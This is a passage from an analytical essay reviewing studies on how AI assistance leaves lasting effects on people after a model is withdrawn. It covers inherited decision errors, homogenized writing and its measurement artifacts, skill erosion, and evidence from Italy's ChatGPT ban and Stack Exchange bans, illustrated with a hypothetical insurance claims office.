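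The 15% figure was not significantly different from either 24% or 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited error. That is probably right given all three experiments, but the third alone is also compatible with a fairly weak effect. In the first two experiments, the warnings made no detectable difference to the evenly split samples.

All of these warnings came before people used the AI. An office that has just withdrawn a model, however, can often say exactly what was wrong with it. A warning like "The old model asked for plumber's reports on small leaks that didn't need them" is much more specific than "AI can make mistakes", and handlers can see from it which way to correct. It seems likely to work better, but none of these experiments tested a warning given when a model was withdrawn.

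Feedback is another possible protection. After practice, participants in most of these experiments never learned whether their answers were right. A later study by Cabitza and Vicente, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues have reanalyzed, compared three ways of giving medical students AI support in a diagnostic task. One group of 70 saw only the AI's advice, a second group of 94 also saw how confident the AI was, and a third group of 57 learned after every case whether they and the AI had been right. All the students then worked unaided on 70 cases. Thirty of those cases depended on a criterion the researchers had not told them about, so the study tested whether students had learned something useful rather than whether they had inherited an error.

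On the 30 hidden-criterion cases, the feedback group got 55.8% right, the advice group 48.0% and the confidence group 46.2%. The feedback group's advantage over the advice group was 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 15.1). Cabitza and Vicente took this as a sign that feedback had helped students learn the criterion.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues are more cautious, because the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive". A student who had learned nothing about the hidden criterion, but had become readier to answer "positive" when in doubt, would also have scored higher. This readiness, called a response criterion, is the kind of threshold that the faulty AI seems to have shifted. The remaining 40 cases give some support to this reading, because the feedback group did worse on them than the advice group, with 74.2% right against 78.3%. Across all 70 cases, the two groups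 scored nearly the same, averaging about 46.4 right with feedback and 45.7 with plain advice.

Feedback during use probably changed how students judged later cases, but it may not have made them better judges. A better test would include hidden-criterion cases for which the right answer is "negative". The researchers also assigned students to groups by month of birth instead of at random, which is probably harmless but adds a little doubt.

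Real feedback is also harder to interpret than being told "wrong". In *Doctors vs. algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw an AI's classification of patients into two types, together with evidence of how the patients responded to a treatment. The two types responded equally well, but the physicians generally trusted the classification and had trouble learning from the evidence against it. In a second experiment, the treatment did not work for anyone, and the physicians failed to realize this. Claims handlers who always ask for a plumber's report get much poorer evidence than these physicians did, because they never see what happens without one.

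### Beliefs two months after one conversation

Most of these studies stop within minutes of the last AI suggestion. An experiment by Corbett and Tangen, also among those that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed, followed people for two months. But it was about beliefs rather than repeated decisions, and its AI was meant to correct people rather than mislead them.

Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who firmly believed a popular misconception about psychology. A third had a personalized conversation with an AI that argued against the misconception, a third read a textbook-style passage, and a third talked to an AI about something neutral. Immediately afterward, people who had talked to the corrective AI rated their belief 37 points lower on a 100-point scale than the neutral group did. The gap was 30 points after ten days and 21 after two months.

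One conversation can therefore leave a difference that lasts at least two months. The gap between the groups shrank by about 16 points in that time, but only 6 of those points came from corrected people returning to their old beliefs. The other 10 came from the neutral group, whose belief in the misconception weakened without any correction. Part of that decline may be a statistical artifact, because the researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and an unusually high rating tends to be lower when measured again.

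The AI's advantage over the textbook passage was much smaller, at 10 points immediately and 8 after two months. Much of the lasting effect therefore came from accurate information, which people could have got from a page of text. A true belief may also last longer than a bad habit, because later experience tends to confirm it. The two-month result therefore shows that a change of mind can outlast the AI that caused it, but not how long an inherited error would last.

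### From a short online task to two years in an office

Nearly all the experiments on inherited errors described here come from one small group of researchers using one task. Vicente and colleagues also cite work by Glickman and Sharot, who used different tasks and participants, as evidence that biases pass from AI to people. The effect is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the pink and yellow cells, but the evidence is still a narrow base for conclusions about offices.

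The most obvious difference is the length of exposure. The 2026 online experiments took an average of 13 or 14 minutes, and participants saw only ten wrong suggestions, as many as a claims handler might see in a morning. Longer exposure could well strengthen the habit. In both 2023 experiments with an unaided phase, participants using the AI made more errors in the second five critical cases than in the first five, apparently because they were checking less. But over two years, a handler also has many more chances to discover that the model is wrong about small leaks and start ignoring it.

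The participants were also beginners who had learned the rule a few minutes earlier. An experienced handler has her own idea of what a small leak needs, formed on hundreds of claims before the model arrived. Experience seems to partly protect people from an AI's errors while it is running. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%. Both groups could see the suggestions whenever they rated a mammogram, so the results don't show whether either group repeated the errors afterward.

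Participants also worked alone, while a handler has colleagues who might catch her mistakes. Suppose two people who have both used the old model independently review each of the 100 critical cases, and they always settle on the right answer if either of them has it. At the students' error rate, both would be wrong on .26 × .26, or about 7%, of the cases, so the second review would cut the errors from 26 to 7. If the second reviewer had never used the model, fewer than one error would remain. In practice, reviewers often see the first decision before they make their own, and a junior handler may not want to contradict a senior one, so two reviewers who had both used the model would probably leave more than 7 errors.

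The nearest thing to workplace evidence is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute summarize in their 2026 paper. After repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out what the model's predictions were based on. This is what we would expect from the threshold explanation, but one case can't show how the clinicians would have changed without the model.

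After a rollback, staff often have an earlier model's suggestions to follow, unlike participants in an unaided phase. If that model is right about small leaks, handlers may quickly lose the inherited habit by following its suggestions, just as they acquired the habit by following the withdrawn model's. In the third 2023 experiment, people who had been working well on their own began to follow bad advice almost as soon as it appeared, and they might follow good advice just as quickly. If so, the medical students' 26% is more relevant to an office that bans AI than to one that switches models. Researchers could test this by adding a third phase to the Lindsay Syndrome task, with a second AI that gets the critical cases right, and then a fourth without any AI, to see whether the old threshold comes back.

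## Whether people go on writing like the model

A claims handler who has stopped asking for needless plumber's reports may still write letters the way the old model did. She might open with "Thank you for reaching out" and list everything that is missing before she mentions money. This habit is harder to test for than the inherited errors in the Lindsay Syndrome experiments, because a letter's style can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers instead look for homogenization, which means that different people's texts become more alike.

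### Measuring how alike texts are

A program called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of texts, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The group's score is the average over all pairs.

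Take three letters and an imaginary encoder that uses only two numbers, one for how much a letter asks for documents and one for how much it promises payment:

- Letter A, "Please send a plumber's report": (1, 0)
- Letter B, "Please send a plumber's report so that we can pay you": (0.8, 0.6)
- Letter C, "We will pay you on Friday": (0, 1)

These vectors all have a length of 1, so the cosine similarity of two letters is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers:

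A and B: (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.6) = 0.8

A and C: (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0

B and C: (0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.6

The average is (0.8 + 0 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.47. Suppose the writer of letter C picks up the model's habit and writes "We will pay you once we have a plumber's report", which the encoder places at (0.6, 0.8). Her letter's similarity to A rises to 0.6 and to B rises to 0.96, so the average rises to about 0.79. Real encoders use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a plain meaning.

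A high average similarity between letters shows that people write like one another, but not that they write like the model. The average would also be high in an office where everyone imitated the same supervisor. To tell these cases apart, an investigator also has to compare the letters with the model's own.

The average can also miss a habit that only a few people keep. If 20 of 100 handlers still write in the model's style, only about 4% of all pairs consist of two of them. Even if the letters in those pairs were 0.30 more alike than the letters in other pairs, the office's average would rise by only about 0.01. This weakness matters because the Lindsay Syndrome results suggest that inherited habits may well be concentrated in a minority.

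### Similarity while people use AI

The best-known experiment on homogenization is reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Independent readers rated the stories from people with access to AI ideas as more novel and more useful.

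Those stories were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher when writers had access to one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. The unaided stories' scores covered a range of only 8.1 points, so these differences are larger than they look. Doshi and Hauser also found that stories from writers with AI access were about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were. Each person wrote only one story, so the experiment can't show how they would have written the next one without AI.

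The petition website Change.org provided a much larger test. In October 2023 it gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australians got it eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) compared the change in petitions in the first three countries with the change in Australia, which stood in for N(t), the history without the model. Access to the tool raised the average similarity of petitions by 0.056, from a base of 0.240.

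However, Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool. Much of the increase therefore probably reflects how the model writes, and is little evidence of whether people had absorbed its style. The study also could not examine the effects of withdrawal, because no country lost the tool during it.

Across studies, people's creative work becomes more alike while they use generative AI, but the effect is fairly small. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at about a third of a standard deviation. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest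 when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation. Most office work is closer to that than to writing stories.

### Similarity after people stop using AI

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest experiment in which people used a model and then had it taken away. Sixty-one students came to a laboratory every day for a week. Each day they had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and then as long as they liked to solve a product design problem. Nobody used ChatGPT on the first and seventh days. On the five days in between, 31 of the students used it and the other 30 did not. A month later, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

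ChatGPT's boost to creativity mostly vanished once it was gone. On day 6, judges gave the ChatGPT users' lists an average total of 39.8 points for novelty, compared with 14.8 for the control group. The next day, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The similarity of the lists did not return fully to normal:

| Day | Did one group have ChatGPT? | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group |
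|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 7 | No | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30 | No | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that homogeneity persists, but the gap between the groups shrank by about four-fifths overnight, from 0.15 to 0.03, once the students worked alone. On the design problem, the gap on day 7 was only 0.02.

The increase to 0.06 on day 30 is harder to explain, because a habit that nobody is reinforcing should fade, not double in strength. The students may have used ChatGPT for their coursework in those three weeks, but the paper does not report whether they did. The object also matters a great deal, since the control group's score varied between 0.30 and 0.48 between days. Perhaps a sponge reveals differences that the day 7 object did not.

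Statistical problems weaken the result further. Thirty-one students form 465 pairs, so one unusual list can shift 30 comparisons. A test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the certainty of the result, and the paper does not explain how it dealt with this. A separate measure of the spread of answers found no difference between the groups on day 7, though the former ChatGPT users' answers were more tightly clustered on day 30. The paper also contains discrepancies. For example, the text reports no significant difference in novelty on day 30, but a table shows the former ChatGPT users significantly ahead.

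Liu and colleagues describe the students' later answers as "AI-like", but they compared those answers only with one another, not with ChatGPT's. The students might have picked up the uses for a sponge that ChatGPT suggests most often, or they might have learned to approach the task in a similar way and thought of uses that ChatGPT would not have suggested.

A larger experiment helps separate these possibilities. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024) asked 460 people to list creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. One group worked alone. Another saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o. A third saw only seven strategies for thinking of uses, based on a well-known brainstorming technique. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

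In this unaided round, people who had seen the strategies wrote lists whose ideas were more alike and less original than those of the control group, who had always worked alone. People who had seen GPT-4o's ideas did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure. The influence of the strategies therefore seems to have lasted longer than that of the specific ideas, at least for a few minutes.

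These results concern how similar the ideas within one person's list were. Kumar and colleagues also compared ideas from different people, which is closer to what homogenization usually means, and found that those from the strategy group were more alike in the unaided round. But the groups had not differed in this way while they had AI help. It would be odd for people to carry over a similarity that was not there before, so this finding may be due to chance.

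The group that saw GPT-4o's ideas may also have had little to carry over, because its members made little use of them. On average they submitted nearly two fewer ideas than they had been shown, and their ideas were less original than GPT-4o's. The students in the longer experiment used ChatGPT for five days and clearly relied on its answers, which may be why they kept some similarity.

In a second experiment, 640 people solved puzzles by finding the one word that links three others. Each puzzle had a single right answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether people's ideas converged. Strategies again seem to have had a more lasting effect than answers. In the unaided round, people who had received guidance from GPT-4o scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had always worked alone, while those who had received the answers did not differ significantly from people who had always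 worked alone.

If the same holds in offices, a model that coaches handlers may have more influence after it is rolled back than one that drafts letters for them to send. A handler who has learned to "list the gaps in the file, then consider payment" can apply that method to claims the model never processed. This is a guess, because both experiments lasted about ten minutes and tested people on puzzles and brainstorming.

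De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of a carry-over in the few studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI. They compare it to fixation, a well-known effect in which seeing examples narrows the ideas people have afterward. They told Dolan that the evidence for a lasting effect is "preliminary".

### How text length can imitate a shared style

In August 2026 Fengming Liu, who was not involved in the student experiment, posted a study of six million comments from two political forums on Reddit. It reported that conservative users, but not progressive ones, had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Liu withdrew the finding three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

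The original encoder represented each comment by the average of the vectors for its words and word fragments. Averages of many numbers vary less than averages of a few, so longer comments got more similar vectors, whatever they were about. When Liu cut the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to ten, their average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a drop eight times the size of the effect in the original study.

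Conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Their similarity score fell along with their length and leveled off at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The original analysis extended the earlier decline into the following years. The actual scores were higher than this projection, and the analysis wrongly counted the gap as a sudden increase in similarity.

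Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, confirmed the error by replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, written by anyone at any time. This removed everything the forum's users had in common except the length of their comments, yet it reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and progressives.

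For the corrected analysis, Liu sorted comments into five bands by length, measured similarity within each band using a better encoder, and averaged the results. The increase among conservative users shrank from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.48. A small effect is still possible, but if people had been drifting toward a shared AI style, individual users' comments should have become more typical of their group after ChatGPT's release, and they did not.

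An increase in text length can cause the same mistake. After ChatGPT's release, answers became slightly longer on two technical sites run by Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The original measure showed a clear rise in similarity on both sites, but the test with random answers of the same length reproduced the full rise, so the added length could explain it.

This problem affects the other studies to different degrees. Doshi and Hauser assigned writers to groups at random and used an encoder designed to compare meanings. When Liu and Shu measured the stories again with three other encoders, including the one that had failed on Reddit, access to one AI idea still made stories more alike. Stories written with AI access were 10–17% longer, but length doesn't seem to explain most of the effect on that weakest encoder's scores.

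The petition study is more exposed to error from text length. Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by 49%, from a base of 110 words, and the added length could explain some of the rise in similarity. Comparing the other countries with Australia doesn't remove this effect, because the tool itself made the petitions longer. Liu and Shu rate the study as at risk, which means only that the error is possible. Some real convergence seems likely, since one model with one set of instructions wrote so many of the petitions. The verbs in petition titles also changed, and that evidence does not depend on an encoder. Short words such as "stop" dominated before the tool arrived, and "implement" and "establish" became much more common afterward.

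Length might also explain part of the puzzling result on day 30 of the student experiment. The former ChatGPT users listed an average of 5.4 kinds of use for a sponge, compared with 4.3 in the control group, so their answers were probably longer. On day 7 the two groups had listed almost the same number, and the gap in similarity was smaller. Liu and colleagues also counted strings of characters that different answers shared, and found more of them among the former ChatGPT users. But longer answers have more chances to match, so length may have affected this measure too. Kumar and colleagues compared ideas one at a time and found no difference in how many ideas the groups listed in the unaided round, which makes length a less likely explanation for their result.

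An office that measures its own letters after a rollback could easily be misled if the old model wrote long letters and handlers working alone write short ones. With an encoder like the one in the original Reddit study, the shorter letters would seem less alike as soon as the model was gone. The managers might conclude that the model's style had faded, even if every handler still opened with its usual phrase. Comparing letters of similar length would largely prevent this.

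Outside events can mislead the office too. Liu and Shu looked at 30 major political events and found that comments on the Reddit forums became more alike for a week or two after each, because everyone was discussing the same news. Letters from a claims office would also become more alike after a big storm. An office that withdrew its model just before storm season might think its handlers were still writing like the model, when their letters were alike because they were all about roof damage.

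### The model's favorite words in speech and science

Some researchers count words instead of comparing whole texts. According to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), words typical of ChatGPT, including "delve", "meticulous" and "boast", are becoming more common in everyday conversation. Speech is useful evidence because people can't paste a model's words into a conversation. But they can still read a model-written script aloud, or pick up "delve" from a colleague who has never used AI.

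In scientific writing, researchers mostly use the words that a model uses unusually often to estimate how much text AI has written or edited. Liu cites studies of biomedical papers and other texts that find AI-assisted writing is increasing across many genres. An abstract full of these words was probably written or edited with a model, so it is little evidence of how its authors write without one.

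Neither kind of study can isolate habit, because people kept using AI throughout. If "delve" is more common this year, the reason could be habit, more use of AI, or exposure to other people's AI-assisted writing. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare people who stopped using AI with similar people who kept using it, and with people who had never started.

A fall in the use of a word is just as ambiguous. Once "delve" is seen as a sign of AI, authors have a reason to delete it from model-written drafts, and developers have a reason to train models to avoid it, as they have done with the names of invented experts. The word could then become rarer while AI use increased.

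After a rollback, handlers might be embarrassed to use words that everyone associates with AI and drop them, but keep less obvious habits, such as listing the missing documents first. The office would therefore learn more by tracking phrases that were common in the old model's letters but that nobody had noticed. If it records its phone calls, it could also check them for those phrases and compare the results with calls from a branch that never had the model.

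### Whether a shared style matters to an organization

Many organizations want a uniform style and write style guides so that customers get the same kind of letter from every employee. If the claims handlers learned to write clear, polite letters from a model, their managers may be glad that they kept the habit after the rollback.

AI can make style more uniform without changing the message much. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes a study in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three language models rewrite thousands of texts. Rewriting cut the variation in the texts' complexity by 21–50%, but 87% of the new versions scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Rewriting also made it slightly harder for software to identify an author's personal characteristics from the text. That could matter to an employer who assesses job applicants by their writing,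 but it would matter little to someone waiting for an insurance payment.

The petitions suggest that a more polished style may not achieve much either. Independent raters thought petitions were better written and more persuasive when their writers had access to the AI tool, but these petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

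Shared content matters more, especially to organizations that depend on new ideas. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes an experiment in which people invented toys using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others. A toy company would have good reason to worry if its designers kept producing such similar ideas after they stopped using the model.

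Framing falls between style and content. The same angry resident might write "Stop the new quarry" or "Implement a review of quarry permits," but would be requesting less with the second. In the claims office, a claimant may be more likely to give up if a letter opens with a list of missing documents than if it opens with "We expect to pay this claim," even if the same receipt is required. The insurer may therefore pay fewer claims when its letters open with the list, even though the handlers' decisions are the same.

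A single similarity score combines all of this, so the office would do better to have someone read a sample of letters and record separately which stock phrases they contain, what they mention first and what they ask for. If the model's phrases survive but requests for documents match those of branches that never had it, the managers can probably leave the phrases alone. If the wording is fresh and varied but the requests have not fallen, the similarity score will be reassuring even though claimants are still paying plumbers $90 for a report on a small leak.

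## Lost skill, workarounds and the return to AI

After a rollback, the claims office might get worse at its work. Handlers who spent two years approving a model's drafts may be slow to settle claims and may misjudge damage they once assessed at a glance. This alone doesn't mean that the model's tendency has survived, since the model may never have made the same mistakes. But handlers who can't judge a claim themselves may rely on the old model's letters, which are still in the shared folder, and so preserve its tendency.

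### Dependence, lost skill and inherited tendencies

Suppose the office tests its handlers on 100 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. They get 90 right with the model and 70 after it is removed. The 20-point drop measures the office's dependence on the model. To find any lasting effect on the handlers, the office must compare them with people who never had the model, as in Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' framework. If handlers at a branch that never had it also get 70 right, the lasting effect is zero, and the office is only missing a useful tool. If they get 80 right, the lasting effect is −10 points, and the former users have either lost skill or never acquired it.

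Even then, the ten extra mistakes may be unrelated to the model's tendency. If some are payments that the office should have questioned and others are needless requests for documents, lost skill is the more likely cause.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The most detailed workplace case involves specialized accounting software rather than a language model. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a firm in Finland with nearly 1,000 employees that stopped using a program its accountants relied on. A fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), draws on 25 interviews with 16 people.

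The program handled depreciation, which spreads the cost of assets like buildings and machines over several years. In Finland, the amount in a company's accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return, and someone has to track the difference. From 2008 the program tracked it automatically. It also produced reports that looked like the official tax form and suggested answers to the tax office's questions, which one accountant remembered copying and pasting. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. The firm relied on one "key user" to keep up with the rules and teach them to everyone else.

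In 2015 managers moved the firm to a single general accounting system that had no functions for this work. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the depreciation differences. "We kind of didn't even know" that the old program did such things, one accountant said. The accountants had heard before the move that the new system would leave out some "luxury feature", but they learned only later that it was this step. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor to reconstruct the figures.

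The missing step is a residual influence of the software, because accountants who had kept doing the work by hand would presumably have known about it. But the result is the opposite of what the program did, since it always recorded the differences and nobody recorded them after it was gone.

The accountants then used what remained of the program to teach themselves the work. They looked up old client records in an offline version, checked their new calculations against its figures and copied its report form into Excel. They also tried to work out its rules from its output, and later wrote manuals. This was sensible, because the program had been very reliable. If it had contained a systematic error, though, the accountants could have copied the error into their spreadsheets and passed it on to new colleagues through the manuals. Neither paper reports that this happened, but it is a plausible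 danger after any withdrawal, because people who have lost a skill find it hard to spot mistakes in the material they are relearning it from.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* describes the loss of skill as a loop. Automation made the work easier and nothing seemed to go wrong, so the accountants stopped checking the results and managers saw no need to enforce training. As skills faded, the work became harder to do by hand and the automation more attractive. The program's reliability strengthened this loop. If an office withdraws a model because of obvious errors, its staff might therefore have lost less skill, since they had more reason to keep checking the results.

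The accountants pleaded with managers to build the automation into the new system. The managers resisted because they thought accountants should have this knowledge themselves, and they made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the more repetitive steps again.

This evidence comes from people's recollections, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after the change. Only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had worked with both systems in this area. One of the three had never done the work by hand before the program arrived, so she had never learned the skill rather than lost it. The firm had used the program for more than a decade according to the earlier paper, but for seven years according to the later one.

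### Experiments that take AI away

The accountants lost their skills over years, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports worse unaided work after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5, which already had the solution to each fraction problem and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem.

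| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the assistant could pass this test without knowing any arithmetic. The second experiment fixed the flaw by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The difference in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

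In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers. These participants later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them.

Skipping also didn't reduce participants' pay, which did not depend on how many problems they solved. A claims handler can't skip a claim, but she can put off the decision by asking for another document. If using AI makes her less persistent, she may ask for plumber's reports as often as the old model did, without having learned the habit from it. None of the three experiments tested this.

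People often cite an earlier classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues as evidence that AI harms learning. High-school mathematics students practiced with a plain GPT assistant, a version designed as a tutor, or no AI. A few minutes later they took an exam on similar problems without help. On a 100-point scale, the plain assistant raised practice scores by 13.7 points and the tutor by 36.1. On the exam, students who had used the plain assistant scored 5.4 points lower than those who had practiced without AI, and students who had used the tutor scored 0.4 points lower.

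Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced these estimates from the original data but found that the exam result was much less certain than it had seemed. The data contain 2,848 results from only 44 classrooms, and the original researchers had assigned whole classrooms to each kind of practice. Students in the same classroom share a teacher and much else, so their results are not independent. Six of the 13 classrooms with the plain assistant had teachers who taught no classroom in the other groups, which makes it hard to separate the assistant's effect from the teacher's.

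With methods designed for so few classrooms, the 95% confidence interval for the plain assistant's effect on the exam ran from 12.4 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Harm is still more likely than benefit, but the interval is also compatible with no effect. The estimated harm fell to 2.0 points when the analysis did not adjust for teachers. The gains during practice remained under every method, so students clearly did better with AI than they could afterward without it. For the tutor, the interval rules out an exam benefit of more than 3.3 points, which is small next to the 36.1-point gain during practice.

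In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues found no harm after they removed AI. In a realistic office task, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Then, without AI, everyone explained the root cause of the problem and answered questions about the case.

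The assistant raised scores on the main task by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among more educated ones. In the part without AI, less educated participants who had used it were still 0.17 standard deviations ahead of those who hadn't. More educated participants had a smaller advantage that was not statistically significant. Among heavy users of the assistant, those who had also worked hard on the task themselves did much better in the part without AI, though again they had chosen how hard to work.

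The two 2026 studies conflict less than they appear to. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people on new problems, while Cruces and colleagues asked participants about the case they had just finished. AI could help someone understand one case and still leave them worse at the next. The Argentine study by Cruces and colleagues also tied pay to performance, which gave participants a reason to keep trying. Cruces and colleagues do not treat the second part of their study as a general test of skill.

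Lasting gains also seem possible on new tasks. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues in which people wrote better without help after practicing with AI. Such a gain is still residual influence, but an office would have no reason to undo it. Practicing with AI could instead teach a handler bad habits if the model's letters were bad examples.

All these participants were students or recruits doing short tasks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, at a lower rate after routine exposure to AI than before. The study covered several medical centers but was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the decline. If AI did cause it, the doctors had probably become less skilled or less watchful. Copying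 the AI would not explain the decline, because the AI points out growths, and doctors who copied it should have found more.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Economists used the ban to study what happens when working programmers suddenly lose an AI tool. They compared the public activity of Italian developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with that of developers in other European countries.

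Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 developers around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely as usual to release new software. Their total activity did not change detectably, and the drop in releases disappeared in the days that followed. Internet users in Italy also searched more for virtual private networks and used Tor more, both of which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost time finding ways around the ban.

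A year later, the two economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a study of over 36,000 developers that reached different results. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced developers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, but their overall output did not change. The economists call their evidence that people circumvented the ban "tentative".

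Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 developers from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and estimated that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. Less experienced developers gained the most productivity from access. Developers also took up new programming languages less often during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier study's window of four days on either side of the ban was too short, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing.

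The longer window is an advantage, especially because the ban began just before Easter, but it doesn't fully explain why beginners did better without ChatGPT in one study and worse in the other. The studies also measured output differently and used different comparison countries, so the effect on beginners is still unsettled.

These studies reveal little about residual influence. They compared Italian developers who had lost ChatGPT with developers elsewhere who still had it, which measures the effect of having access. To find a lasting effect, they would have needed to include developers who had never used it. They also did not check whether Italians kept writing code the way ChatGPT does. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, and developers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether switching tools or using VPNs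 had distorted their results and concluded that any such effect was unlikely to be large.

### Stack Exchange bans and covert use

An organization that bans a model can't be sure people have stopped using it. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. They looked at Stack Exchange, where 18 communities banned AI-generated answers within about four months of ChatGPT's release. Moderators used detection software and their own judgment to find such answers, and could suspend people who posted them.

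Ma and colleagues ran a detector on about 230,000 answers and counted an answer as AI-generated if the detector rated it more than 90% likely to be. By this measure, AI had written 3.6% of the answers. Before the bans, the rate was similar in communities that later banned AI answers and those that didn't. Afterward it rose slightly in the communities without a ban and fell sharply, but never to zero, in those with one.

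AI use may have fallen less than the detector indicated. Contributors can often escape detection by rewriting a chatbot's answer, and a ban gives them a reason to do so. The detector can also wrongly flag people who merely write like a model. An office that scanned its letters after a rollback would therefore have trouble telling whether a suspicious letter came from covert use or from a writing habit the handler picked up earlier.

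Answers came more slowly under the bans, which might tempt people to break them. Communities with a ban received 13% more questions, but the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Both changes occurred only in communities outside science and technology. Ma and colleagues also found that people wrote longer answers and put more effort into them after the bans, which may explain some of the delay. A claims handler with a daily target has more reason to open a chatbot on her phone than a Stack Exchange volunteer, who can leave a question for someone else.

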